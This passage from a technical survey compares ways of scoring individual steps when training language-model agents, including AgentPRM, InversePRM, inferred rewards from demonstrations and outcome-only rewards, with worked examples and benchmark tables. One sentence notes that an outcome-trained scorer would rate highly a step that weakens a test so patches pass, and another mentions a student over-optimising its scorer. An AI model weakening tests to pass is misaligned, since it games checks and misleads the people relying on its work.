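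### Averaging over whole attempts

Choudhury's AgentPRM avoids going back. Every attempt starts from the beginning, and the student attempts each task many times, so that some attempts pass through the same states. Training repeats three stages:

1. The student attempts the tasks. For each step taken in each state, a program averages the later rewards of all the attempts that took that step there.
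2. The scorer, itself a language model, learns to predict these averages from the history and the step.
3. The student trains against the scorer. In states from the first stage, it writes alternative steps, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's student.

Suppose eight attempts at a household task reach the same state, in which the agent still has to find a mug. Five go to the shelf, and three of those eventually succeed. The other three open the fridge, and one of those succeeds. The targets are 3/5 = 0.6 for the shelf and 1/3 = 0.33 for the fridge. Half of the eight attempts succeed, so the estimated advantage is +0.1 for the shelf and −0.17 for the fridge. The formula can also discount slow successes. With a discount factor of 0.95, a success ten steps later would count as 0.6 instead of 1.

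The averaging only helps when attempts overlap. If just one attempt took a particular step in a particular state, the target is that attempt's result, so a careless step in an attempt that succeeds by luck gets full credit, as it does in GRPO. Exact overlaps become rarer as the history grows, and the scorer then has to average across attempts by giving similar histories similar scores.

The rounds have to repeat because Q depends on the student. For example, a coding agent might either patch a symptom and submit, which works 60% of the time, or open a debugger. Once the debugger is open, reading the trace always leads to success and anything else fails, but the student reads the trace only 10% of the time. The first scorer therefore gives 0.6 to the patch, 0.1 to opening the debugger and 1 to reading the trace. The student can learn from that last score to read the trace more often. If it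 reads the trace 80% of the time by the next round, the score for opening the debugger rises to 0.8 and overtakes the patch's.

Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text-based household game with tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A 3-billion-parameter model served as the student and another as the scorer. The student started from SFT and made 10,000 attempts in each round. The test had 134 tasks of up to 30 steps:

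| Student | Success on its own | Success when the scorer picks from 16 candidates at each step |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, solved 76.1% with prompting alone. Chance could explain the third round's gain of only three tasks, but not the total gain of 31.

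This gain came from changing both the training signal and the states, so the results don't separate their effects. The SFT student had copied recorded steps, while AgentPRM scored the student's own steps in states the student had recently reached. The results also don't show how much step scores improve on a pass-or-fail reward, because Choudhury considered training on outcome rewards infeasible in this setting.

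### The same scorer in different states

One of Choudhury's side experiments changed only the states used in the third stage of the first round, keeping the starting student and the scorer the same. Normally these are states that the student has visited. In the variant, half came from the student and half from a teacher that solved 91.0% of the tasks. The student learned faster, and its peak success rate rose from 73.9% to 82%.

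As with DAgger, the student needs to train in its own states, but it also needs practice in states that it rarely reaches now and will start to visit as it improves. In the debugger example, a student that almost never opens the debugger gets almost no practice at reading the trace. The teacher's histories provide those states, and the student's own histories keep its mistakes in the training data, so training needs both.

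The scorer was trained only on the student's attempts, so its scores were probably less accurate in the teacher's states, but those states still helped. The gap between the peaks of the two training curves is about 11 of 134 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain.

Another variant kept the student's states but changed the steps it tried from them. During training, the student received an extra instruction to form a strategy, such as a guess about where the object might be, and to explore different ones. The program removed this instruction from the text that the student learned from. The variant raised the peak to 84%. The scorer can only choose among the steps it receives, and here better candidate steps helped about as much as better states.

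*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training agents that operate phone and computer screens. It also starts from the teacher's states, using snapshots of the environment saved along successful teacher trajectories. The student first practises single steps, earning a reward for matching the teacher's action. On tasks it can partly solve, it then starts from a late snapshot and finishes the task by itself. Each time it succeeds often enough, the starting point moves one snapshot earlier, until the student does the whole task.

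On 60 unseen computer tasks, the student succeeded in 57.9% of attempts, compared with 50.8% after SFT on the same teacher trajectories and 45.8% after ordinary GRPO from the start of each task. The method and SFT both had a 70.0% success rate on the training tasks, so SFT's gains carried over less well to new ones. On unseen phone tasks, the method led SFT by only two points. By the end of training on the computer tasks, 87% of the training was on full tasks, so the student eventually trained in states produced by its own actions. The comparison with SFT can't separate the effect of those states from the effect of the rewards.

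### Mixing in a reference policy

Choudhury's other side experiment kept the states and changed the scorer's target. It used a reference policy μ, an existing agent of moderate ability, and combined two estimates:

```
target = (1 − α) · Q(s,a) for the student + α · A(s,a) for the reference policy
```

The second term is how much step a would improve the expected result if the reference policy finished the task. With α = 0, the target is the ordinary reinforcement-learning one. With α = 1, it becomes a form of imitation learning that the older algorithm AGGREVATE uses. The student then learns which steps would help the reference policy most, which may not be the steps that policy would take. Foster and colleagues used similar feedback in their example of a teacher that reports how good each action is.

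Mixing in the reference policy's advantages can correct a noisy estimate. Suppose two steps have student scores of 0.50 and 0.55, but the second is an overestimate based on few attempts. If the reference policy's advantages are +0.2 and −0.1, the targets at α = 0.5 are 0.35 and 0.225, so the first step now ranks higher.

With 10,000 student attempts and no mixing, the student's success rate fell from about 64% to 32% before recovering. With mixing at α = 0.5, it rose steadily to 82.0%, compared with 65.0% for the reference policy, so the student can surpass the policy that guides it. But mixing also used more data, because the estimate of the reference policy's value came from 70,000 attempts. Those attempts may account for some of the added stability, and the experiment doesn't show whether 70,000 attempts by the student would have worked as well.

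Setlur and colleagues had proposed a similar combination for mathematics in 2024. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* describes their reward as the current model's chance of success plus the progress a reference policy would gain from the latest step.

### Promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, use the same name as Choudhury for a different method. Their scorer learns two things at once. Promise is Q, the chance of eventual success, and progress is the change in Q from one step to the next. The training loss adds the error in each:

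```
loss = error in Q(s_t,a_t) + β · error in [ Q(s_t,a_t) − Q(s_(t-1),a_(t-1)) ]
```

If a shopping agent's chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after it opens the right product page, the step has a promise of 0.5 and a progress of 0.2. A pointless click on that page would also have a promise close to 0.5, but no progress.

Xi and colleagues also estimate Q without sending the agent back, using temporal-difference learning. The target for each step combines the scorer's own predictions for later steps with the final result, which removes the need for most of the repeated continuations. The Monte Carlo method they compared it with used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens and gave slightly worse results on the agent tasks.

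That Monte Carlo method was crude because it labelled a step 1 if at least one of 16 continuations from it succeeded. A step from which the agent succeeds only 10% of the time would get a 1 with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. Labelling each step with the share of successes, as in the example of 12 out of 16, would keep much more information from the same continuations.

The main tests used the scorers to guide a search. At each step, the program kept eight partial attempts, generated eight possible next steps for each, and kept the eight best results. With a 3-billion-parameter agent, the scores were:

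| Scorer | WebShop (online shopping) | BabyAI (grid world) | TextCraft (crafting game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict outcomes | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Trained on promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The promise-only scorer also used simpler labels, so the table overstates the effect of the progress term. Results still got worse in a separate test that removed only this term. Xi and colleagues also ran a short reinforcement-learning experiment on BabyAI and TextCraft, in which their scorer gave steadier and faster improvement than the others. This experiment is the only evidence on training an agent with the scores.

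The definition of progress works only if the environment responds predictably. Otherwise, the change in Q includes luck. Suppose a search is equally likely to return a useful page, from which the agent succeeds 90% of the time, or a useless one, from which it succeeds 10% of the time. The search then has a Q of 0.5, so an ordinary next step gets about 0.4 of progress after the useful page and about −0.4 after the useless one. An advantage avoids this by comparing each step with the average step in the same state, after the page has loaded.

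### When an agent cannot go back

Repeated continuations take a lot of computation even when they are possible. According to *ProAct* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model takes three to six seconds to reason and act once. Scoring every step of one 50-step attempt with 16 continuations each would take about 20,000 further steps, or 17 to 33 hours if the agent ran them one after another. *ProAct* reduces this computation by finishing the attempts with random actions. Each score then estimates the value of a state to an agent that acts at random from there on. This may be informative in a simple game, but random commands would almost never repair software, so nearly every step would score zero.

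Going back also requires returning the environment to its earlier state. Replaying the earlier actions takes time and may produce a different state if a page loads more slowly the second time. In Chai and colleagues' experiments, replaying ten steps took 11 to 16 seconds, while restoring a snapshot took about three. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that when each return means relaunching a program from a saved file, an agent either explores fewer alternatives or uses a lot of time and memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) can roll a sandbox (an isolated copy of a computer system) back within milliseconds, or make many copies of it from any point in an attempt.

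Snapshots make Monte Carlo scoring practical for work that stays inside the sandbox. Restoring one can bring back a deleted file, but it can't undo an email that has reached a customer. Chai and colleagues note that restoring a snapshot doesn't guarantee the same future when external services are involved. A developer can simulate the customer, but the scores then estimate success with simulated customers rather than real ones.

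Other methods, like Choudhury's, use states that several ordinary attempts happen to share. *RewardFlow* (2026) joins the attempts into a graph of states and calculates a reward for each action from the observed transitions and final results, without training a separate scorer. This takes little compute, but it depends on states recurring, which is common in a small game and rare when the state includes every word the agent has written.

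### Reading scores from a trained model

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) scores steps by comparing two existing models, one trained with reinforcement learning and the reference model it started from, so it needs no continuations and no new scorer. If the trained model gives a step a higher probability than the reference does, steps of this kind presumably led to reward during training.

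The argument assumes that training maximised reward minus a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference π_ref. In each state, the best policy then solves

```
maximise   Σ π(a|s) · [ Q(s,a) − β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ]
solution   π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a)/β ) / Z(s)
```

where the sum runs over all actions and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The value of the state turns out to be V(s) = β log Z(s). Taking logs and rearranging gives

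```
β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q(s,a) − V(s)
```

The right-hand side is an advantage, which Oh and colleagues call the progress advantage. As a check, if β = 1 and two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0 and reference probabilities of 50% each, the best policy gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. The log-ratios are +0.38 and −0.62, which differ by exactly 1, as the Q-values do. The progress advantage differs slightly from the usual advantage because V(s) includes the KL penalty, so the scores average slightly above zero under the trained policy.

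Earlier work had treated the same log-ratio as a reward. In the general case, the reward for a step is

```
r(s_t,a_t) = β log( π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + V(s_t) − E[ V(s_(t+1)) ]
```

When a model only writes text, its output determines the next state. If we add up the rewards over a whole attempt, the state values V then cancel, except for the value of the starting state. All attempts at a task share that value, so their total log-ratios rank them correctly by reward. In a random environment, the next state may be better or worse than expected, so the values no longer cancel.

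Suppose an agent has only one sensible command, and it works half the time. Both models give the command a probability of 1, so its log-ratio is zero whether the attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0. The log-ratio therefore fails as a measure of reward, but zero is the correct advantage in both cases because the agent had no better choice.

Oh and colleagues tested the scores by having an agent attempt each task eight times and choosing one attempt. The table shows the average success rate over four benchmarks of tool use, shopping and customer service:

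| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random, on average | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Best trained scorer, ThinkPRM-14B | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The progress advantage closed about half of the gap between random and perfect choice, while ThinkPRM, the trained scorer, closed almost none. But ThinkPRM was trained on mathematical reasoning, so it was a weak baseline for agent tasks. Oh and colleagues also trained a version of Xi and colleagues' scorer on WebShop itself. It chose a successful attempt on 33 of 100 tasks, compared with 35 for the progress advantage and an average of 31 for random choice. The two-task difference between this scorer and the progress advantage is too small to show which is better.

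The main results are also optimistic because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining the scores for individual tokens, such as averaging over tokens and then taking the minimum over steps, and reported the best one for each model and benchmark. With the same combination for all models and benchmarks, the progress advantage still had the best average rank of the eight methods, but its lead was smaller.

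The identity holds for the true reference and a fully optimised policy, but developers rarely release every intermediate model, so most of the tests used the public base model as a stand-in. In a controlled experiment on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with predictable moves, scoring with the true reference selected a successful attempt for every puzzle, while scoring with the stand-in beat random choice by only 4.1 points. On FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, even scoring with the true reference fell far short of perfect selection. We should expect this because an advantage leaves out luck, which helps determine which attempts succeed.

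Some training methods limit each update by clipping instead of using a KL penalty. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy within the clipping limits stays close to the reference. This is not enough for the identity to hold, because a policy can be close to the reference without having the exponential form in the solution above.

The other tests concerned monitoring. The progress advantage was better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, at predicting whether airline customer-service attempts would succeed, but worse on retail tasks. It also helped find the decisive mistake in failed attempts by groups of agents. None of these experiments trained an agent on the scores. A scorer that picks well among eight ordinary attempts may still fail when a student is trained to maximise its scores, as happened when Choudhury's student over-optimised its scorer.

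Training on these scores would resemble on-policy distillation, whose weights are also log-ratios. If the teacher is the model trained with reinforcement learning and the student starts as a copy of the reference, the two scores are identical at first. They differ once the student changes, because the distillation score becomes zero when the student matches the teacher, while the progress advantage stays fixed, so it continues to favour the same steps.

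### Whether step labels are necessary

All of these methods assume that scores for individual steps contain useful information that the final result lacks. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare two fixed datasets of attempts, one with the true reward for every step and the other with only the total. They prove that the second is almost as informative, in the sense that the amount of data needed grows by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

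The method is to fit a reward for each step so that the rewards in every attempt add up to the observed total. For any policy π, the error in its predicted performance is then at most proportional to

```
H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )
```

H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. C is the largest ratio between how often π and the policy that collected the data take any one step in any one state.

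Fitting rewards to the total for each attempt also limits the errors in each part of an attempt, if many attempts pass through the same state. This is surprising, because fitted rewards that are far too high early in an attempt and far too low later could still give the right total. But attempts that share a state reach it and leave it by different routes. An error that depends on the route in would sometimes be followed by a route out whose errors don't cancel it, making the total wrong.

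For language-model agents, the difficulty is C. Their state is the full history, so only one route leads to each state, and C multiplies over the steps in the same way as the state ratio for recorded demonstrations. If a policy is 10% more likely than the data-collecting policy to take each of 50 recorded steps, C is at least 1.1^50, or about 117. The data needed grow in proportion to both C and H³, so doubling the task length multiplies them by eight even if C stays the same. Step labels wouldn't remove this need for coverage.

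Jia and colleagues also examine which estimated step scores can safely be added up over an attempt. The advantage function of any policy μ works, because the expected total of μ's advantages along another policy's attempts equals the difference in performance between the two policies. A policy that maximises this total therefore also maximises performance. Q-values don't have this property, and Jia and colleagues construct a task in which maximising their total loses at least a third of the possible reward.

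The debugger example shows why. Patching and then submitting has Q-values of 0.6 and 0.6, which sum to 1.2. Opening the debugger and then reading the trace has Q-values of 0.1 and 1, which sum to only 1.1, even though this route always succeeds. The sum counts the patch's chance of success twice. With advantages, submitting adds 0 and reading the trace adds 0.9, so the debugger route scores 0.4 higher, which is the true difference in success rate. Choudhury's AgentPRM avoids the problem because it compares steps only within the same state, where Q-values and advantages give the same ranking.

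Even with advantages, small errors can add up. If the scorer's mean squared error is ε, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 2H√(Cε), plus any shortfall in the optimisation. For a 50-step task (H = 50) with perfect coverage (C = 1) and a root-mean-square error of 0.01 (ε = 0.0001), this bound is 1, the whole range of a pass-or-fail reward. This is a worst case, but the bound is even higher when the student visits states where the scorer had little data, because C is then larger.

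These results for fixed datasets partly carry over to an agent that collects its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that outcome rewards are nearly as good as step rewards if some single distribution of data could cover all the policies being considered. But it also constructs a family of two-step problems where the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² given step rewards, but exponentially in d given only outcome rewards, where d is the number of unknown parameters in the reward. Step rewards can therefore be essential, though the construction doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure.

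In both papers, the environment supplies the true step rewards. A scorer like Choudhury's learns only from outcomes, so it can't add information about which steps succeed. It is useful in practice because it pools evidence from many attempts, gives a score before an attempt ends, and can rate a step that the student has proposed but not carried out. Jia and colleagues likewise suggest that any advantage of process supervision in experiments probably comes from the limits of current algorithms.

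A score based on outcomes also repeats any fault in the outcome reward. If weakening a test reliably makes patches pass, the scorer learns to rate that step highly. The human labels in Uesato and colleagues' study showed whether the reasoning was sound, which the final answers did not. An agent's scorer needs similar information to reward good procedure, and Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, is meant to get it from the teacher's demonstrations.

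## Step scores inferred from demonstrations

Developers usually train a student model to copy demonstrations. They can instead use the demonstrations to train a scorer that infers the teacher's goals, then train the student using its scores. Students trained this way have often done better than clones trained on the same demonstrations. In most of these experiments, however, the student also chose its own actions during training, so it differed from the clones in the states it trained on as well as in its training signal.

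### A game between a scorer and a student

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as a more generalisable alternative to cloning, because it tries to identify what matters in the teacher's trajectories instead of copying each action. Choudhury writes the problem as a game between a student π and a scorer r:

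```
min over π, max over r:   E[ r(s,a) ] on the teacher's steps
                        − E[ r(s,a) ] on the student's steps
```

The scorer and the student train in turns. The scorer looks for a reward under which the teacher does much better than the student, and the student then changes its behaviour to earn more of that reward. In Choudhury's version, the scorer learns to rate the teacher's steps above those of all past students, so the current student can't earn more reward by returning to an old mistake. Training ends when no available reward distinguishes the student from the teacher.

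In practice, the scorer is often a classifier, called a discriminator, that estimates the probability D that a step came from the teacher. Many methods turn this probability into a reward with the formula

```
score = log D − log(1 − D)
```

Suppose the scorer gets equal numbers of steps from each model, and the teacher accounts for three in four of the cases where an agent runs the failing test before editing. For that step, D is 0.75 and the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If the student learns to do this as often as the teacher, D falls to 0.5 and the score to zero. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies with this formula, points out that the score measures resemblance to the teacher, not success at the task.

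Unlike DAgger or on-policy distillation, the game requires only recorded demonstrations from the teacher. But the student usually has to act in an environment to produce steps to compare with them.

### InversePRM

Solving the game directly is expensive, because each new reward poses a fresh reinforcement-learning problem. Choudhury's InversePRM avoids this by learning Q-values and reading the reward off them. If Q(s,a) is the total reward the student can expect after a step, then the reward for that one step is the difference between two successive Q-values:

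```
r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · Q(s',a')
```

Here s' is the next state, a' is the step the current student would take there, and γ is the discount factor. Each round of training has three stages:

1. The student attempts the tasks. Its transitions (a state, the step taken and the next state) join a negative dataset with those of earlier students, and the teacher's transitions form the positive dataset. In both sets, the current student supplies the next step a'.
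2. The scorer learns to classify transitions by the difference in Q.
3. The student trains against the scorer in the states it has just visited, as in Choudhury's AgentPRM.

With ΔQ for the difference and σ for the function that turns any number into a probability, the classification loss is

```
loss = − E[ log σ(ΔQ) ] on the teacher's transitions
       − E[ log(1 − σ(ΔQ)) ] on the student's transitions
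```

The formula here follows the paper's description, but the paper's printed version has the opposite sign on the last term, which would train the scorer to classify the student's steps as the teacher's. If a teacher's step has a Q-value of 2 and the student's next step has a Q-value of 1, the difference with γ = 1 is 1. The scorer then assigns a 73% probability that the transition is the teacher's, and the loss is 0.31.

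Because Q adds up future rewards, it can in principle teach recovery that no demonstration contains. Suppose that steps typical of the teacher earn +1, steps that only the student takes earn −1, and five steps remain after a mistake. The teacher never had to recover, so each recovery step earns −1. A student that recovers in one step earns −1 + 4 = 3, while one that takes three steps earns −3 + 2 = −1. The faster recovery therefore has the higher Q-value. The scorer can learn this only from attempts in which the student went wrong, so its training data must include states that the student itself reached.

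Choudhury tested InversePRM on ALFWorld, the household text game, with 10,000 demonstrations from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The student had 3 billion parameters, and the negative dataset held 10,000 attempts. The table also shows the hardest category for the cloned student, in which the agent has to find and place two objects:

| Policy | All 134 tasks | 17 two-object tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the demonstrations | 63.4% | 29.4% |
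| InversePRM, starting student | 64.9% | 35.3% |
| InversePRM, after round 1 | 82.8% | 35.3% |
| InversePRM, after round 2 | 86.6% | 64.7% |
| Teacher | 91.0% | 94.1% |

After two rounds, InversePRM solved 31 more tasks than SFT, a gap too large to attribute to chance in the choice of tasks. Each method solved 19 of the 24 simplest tasks, which only require moving one object. This fits the idea that drift reduces success more on tasks with more parts, though each category has few tasks.

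### A new signal or new states

Choudhury argues that a cloned student struggles to recover once it leaves the teacher's path, whereas InversePRM interacts with the environment and corrects its mistakes. This explanation attributes much of the improvement to the states used in training. But SFT trained only in the teacher's states, while InversePRM trained in the student's states with a different signal, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

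Separating them would take four students trained from the same starting point and the same demonstrations:

| Training signal | In the teacher's states | In the student's states |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the teacher's step | SFT | DAgger |
| Score the student's own step | Inferred scores, recorded states | InversePRM |

Choudhury did not run two baselines that would help explain the gain. DAgger would test whether new states are enough, and a student with inferred scores in recorded states would test whether the new signal is enough. Either explanation would be sufficient if its baseline came close to 86.6%. The teacher was a model that could have labelled the student's states for DAgger, and the corrections of Lauffer and colleagues show that this is practical for language-model agents. The experiment also covers only one text game and one size of student.

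With Choudhury's outcome-based AgentPRM, the same starting student peaked at a 73.9% success rate in the first round, or 82% when half the training states came from the same teacher. The demonstrations therefore helped about as much when they supplied states for a scorer trained on outcomes as when they trained the scorer itself. After two rounds, ordinary AgentPRM reached 85.8%, one task behind InversePRM. The inferred scores seem to have helped the student learn faster, but not reach a much higher success rate. Choudhury also reports that they required far fewer attempts, but gives the same AgentPRM results for 10,000 attempts per round in one place and for 70,000 in another.

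The scorer also helped little until the student had trained against it. When it chose among up to 32 candidate steps from the starting student, the success rate rose only from 64.9% to 69.0%. The same scorer raised the round-1 student's success rate to 88.0%. One possible reason is that the starting student seldom proposed a good step for the scorer to choose.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) comes closer to changing only the signal. The student first learns by SFT, then proposes four steps in each recorded state. The program discards any that are equivalent to the teacher's step and keeps the most likely of the rest as the rejected step. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate scorer, to raise the probability of the teacher's step relative to the rejected one. For example, if the teacher looks up an order before refunding it and the student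 would refund it immediately, the student learns from its own probable mistake, but the program never carries out the refund.

This training can produce large gains without letting the student act in the environment. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, a 9-billion-parameter student succeeded on 21.7% of tasks after SFT and 41.4% after this training. Online GRPO reached 40.0%. On a tool-use benchmark, a 2-billion-parameter student rose from 57.1% to 90.9%.

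The states did change somewhat, however. Chen and Yuille rewrite each example in several formats to stop the student from learning differences in format. Some versions insert an earlier error and its correction into the history, so the student practises in artificial states that follow a recovery. Part of the gain over plain SFT may come from these rewrites. Chen and Yuille also prove that, in an idealised case where the rejected step is a random sample from the student, the preference loss at first pushes the student in the same direction as SFT. Any benefit beyond SFT must then come from later updates, from choosing likely mistakes or from the rewritten examples.

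### Why a scorer might help without adding information

A general objection to learning a scorer from demonstrations is that everything the scorer contains about the teacher came from the demonstrations, and a student could have learned from those directly. Processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any, a result known as the data processing inequality. Having the student generate more text also adds no information about what the teacher wanted.

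*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) makes this objection precise for learning from pairwise preferences between responses. Every policy defines a scorer that rates a response by the log-probability the policy gives it. The paper proves that if these are the only scorers available and optimisation is perfect, fitting the best scorer and then finding the best policy for it leads to the same policy as fitting the policy directly.

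In practice, online DPO did better than offline DPO when Swamy and colleagues used the same set of preferences for both to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model to write summaries. Offline DPO trained the model on the recorded pairs. Online DPO trained a scorer on those pairs, had the model write 25 summaries of each text, and applied the same loss to the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. With the same number of updates, GPT-4o rated the model's summaries above human ones 49.7% of the time after offline training and 56.1% after online training.

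After ruling out several other explanations, Swamy and colleagues propose that judging is often simpler to learn than acting. For example, checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, so training first finds a simple scorer. This step adds no information, but it restricts reinforcement learning to policies that are best for some simple scorer, instead of all policies that fit the data. In support, they found that a scorer much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

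The explanation predicts that online training won't help when judging is as hard as acting, and two experiments support this. With two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other experiment, the score was the overlap with a hidden reference summary. A scorer would need the reference text, and a model with that text could reproduce it. Online training changed the overlap from 0.354 to 0.352.

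The argument is weaker for process reward models that predict Q-values. A standard such as "the bug is fixed and the tests are unchanged" may be simple, but the Q-value of opening a file depends on everything the agent might do next. An agent with accurate Q-values could act well by choosing the action with the highest one, so learning them can't be much easier than learning to act well. InversePRM learns Q-values and obtains the simpler reward only by taking the difference between them.

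However, the objection is weaker for agents. Swamy and colleagues analyse models that only append text, so the result of each action is known in advance. When an agent opens a cupboard or runs a test, it learns how the environment responds, which the demonstrations may not show. An agent trained with InversePRM could therefore learn about the consequences of mistakes, even though it learned nothing more about the teacher's aims. A DAgger student would have had access to the same information, because it also acts in the environment.

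### Inferred standards for reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, test whether a scorer can learn the quality of written reasoning from demonstrations, not just the teacher's style. They warn that labelling all the teacher's text good and all the student's text bad encourages the scorer to separate them by style. Their method, R-AIRL, therefore includes text from both writers in the good and bad examples. The good examples are the teacher's solutions and any student solutions with the same final answer. The bad examples are student solutions with a different final answer and copies of the teacher's solutions with errors inserted.

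They trained three models on each of three datasets, covering school mathematics, medicine and general science. The scorer learned to judge either the end of a solution, every 15th token or every token:

| Training | Average accuracy over nine settings | Settings better than SFT | Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.9% | – | 70.1% |
| Score at the end | 68.6% | 7 | 85.8% |
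| Score every 15 tokens | 65.2% | 6 | 78.8% |
| Score every token | 60.0% | 4 | 38.4% |

Average results got worse as the scorer judged each solution more often, which weakens the case that the benefit comes from inferred step scores. The version that scored only the end of a solution worked best, and its training labels depended largely on whether the final answer agreed with the teacher's, so it resembled an outcome reward. According to Fanconi and colleagues, dense scoring is unstable because judging every token amplifies the scorer's errors.

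The experiment didn't test whether step-by-step credit helps, because the program averaged the scores over each solution and gave all its tokens the same advantage. The scores did contain information about individual steps. When the researchers inserted one error into a correct solution, the largest drop in score fell within seven tokens of the error up to 86.1% of the time, 30 points above chance. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions also beat random choice in 26 of 27 settings. A scorer can therefore be good at finding errors and ranking solutions but still be unreliable as a training target.

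*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method that trains one language model as both student and critic. The student answers a question. The critic sees that answer beside the teacher's and reasons about the two before picking one as the teacher's or calling a tie. The student earns a reward if the critic picks the student's answer, and a smaller reward for a tie.

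| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| Iterative DPO, teacher's answer preferred | 40.4% | 36.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a true checker | 57.7% | 66.2% |

In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, so checking an answer is much easier than finding one. RARO came within about three points of training with a true checker on this task. In DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems, RARO beat SFT by 15 points, although Cai and colleagues say that checking an answer there often requires solving the problem from scratch. This looks like evidence that a scorer can help even when judging an answer is no easier than producing one.

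But the critic is given the teacher's answer, so it can call a tie when the two answers agree without having to solve the problem. When Cai and colleagues removed the side-by-side comparison from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its DeepMath accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9%, close to the 35.7% for SFT. The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because the demonstrations contained answers without reasoning. SFT therefore taught the model to answer directly, while RARO let it work out a method and learn to backtrack. Some of RARO's gain probably comes from reinforcing the student's own reasoning, which cloning these answers could not do.

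Two other methods add information about outcomes. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains its discriminator only on student attempts that pass a checker, and uses its score only for those attempts. The discriminator therefore has to learn how human solutions differ from the student's correct ones, and can't rely on spotting wrong answers. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) learn a reward for every token in mathematics and coding. Their published algorithm uses an outcome reward to decide which student attempts receive the weights that the theory prescribes, although they describe the method as learning from the teacher's trajectories alone. They point out that an explicit reward is easier than a cloned policy to combine with other rewards, such as a penalty for needlessly long reasoning.

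### A teacher trained alongside the student

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, combine an inferred score with a substitute for DAgger's teacher. Their method, FA-OPD, trains a generative model on robot demonstrations and keeps updating it as the student changes. The model scores how much each of the student's actions resembles the demonstrations. It also proposes an action in every state the student visits, so the student gets corrections without anyone consulting the original teacher. The student maximises

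```
total score − β · (squared distance from the proposed actions)
```

where β sets how strongly the student copies the proposals.

On a task where a robot arm picks up a block, FA-OPD succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the better of two cloned policies. It had no advantage on a task where a four-legged robot walks to a goal (82.3% against 83.3%), which Wan and colleagues attribute to the demonstrations already covering the simple path. State drift should produce this difference between the tasks. Older versions of the scorer game were much less reliable. On the block task, GAIL succeeded 28% of the time and AIRL never succeeded.

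A test on the block task varied β, the weight on copying, and came close to comparing the two signals in states the student itself reached. With β = 0, the student learned from scores alone and did worse than with β between 0.5 and 2, where it used both signals. Raising β to 10 made copying dominate and slowed learning considerably. Wan and colleagues suggest that the scores encourage useful exploration but become unreliable far from the demonstrations, while the proposed actions keep the student close to them.

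The quality of the demonstrations also matters. In a simulated walking task, Wan and colleagues trained on demonstrations of five different standards:

| Average return of the demonstrations | Better of two cloned policies | FA-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| 265 | 247 | 99 |
| 1,966 | 1,342 | 2,093 |
| 2,662 | 1,710 | 2,618 |
| 4,654 | 1,815 | 4,061 |
| 5,357 | 2,091 | 4,287 |

With the worst demonstrations, the scorer didn't learn a useful standard, and cloning did better than FA-OPD. With the others, FA-OPD recovered much more of the teacher's performance than cloning did. The FA-OPD students encountered new states as well as receiving a new signal, so the gap doesn't measure the scorer's contribution alone.

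A robot can also erase a mistake more completely than a language-model agent can. Once the arm is back in position, its state may match one in the demonstrations. A coding agent that breaks an import and repairs it still has the mistake in its history. A strict discriminator could use that history to identify the student and give every later step a low score, however good the repair. Recovery would earn a coding agent a higher Q-value, as it did in the example, only if the scorer learns to treat a repaired history like a clean one.

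### Many standards fit the same demonstrations

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed because several rewards can lead to the same best policy. A reward of zero for everything is an extreme case, since it makes all behaviour, including the teacher's, equally good.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Let h(s) be any number attached to each state, and change the reward to

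```
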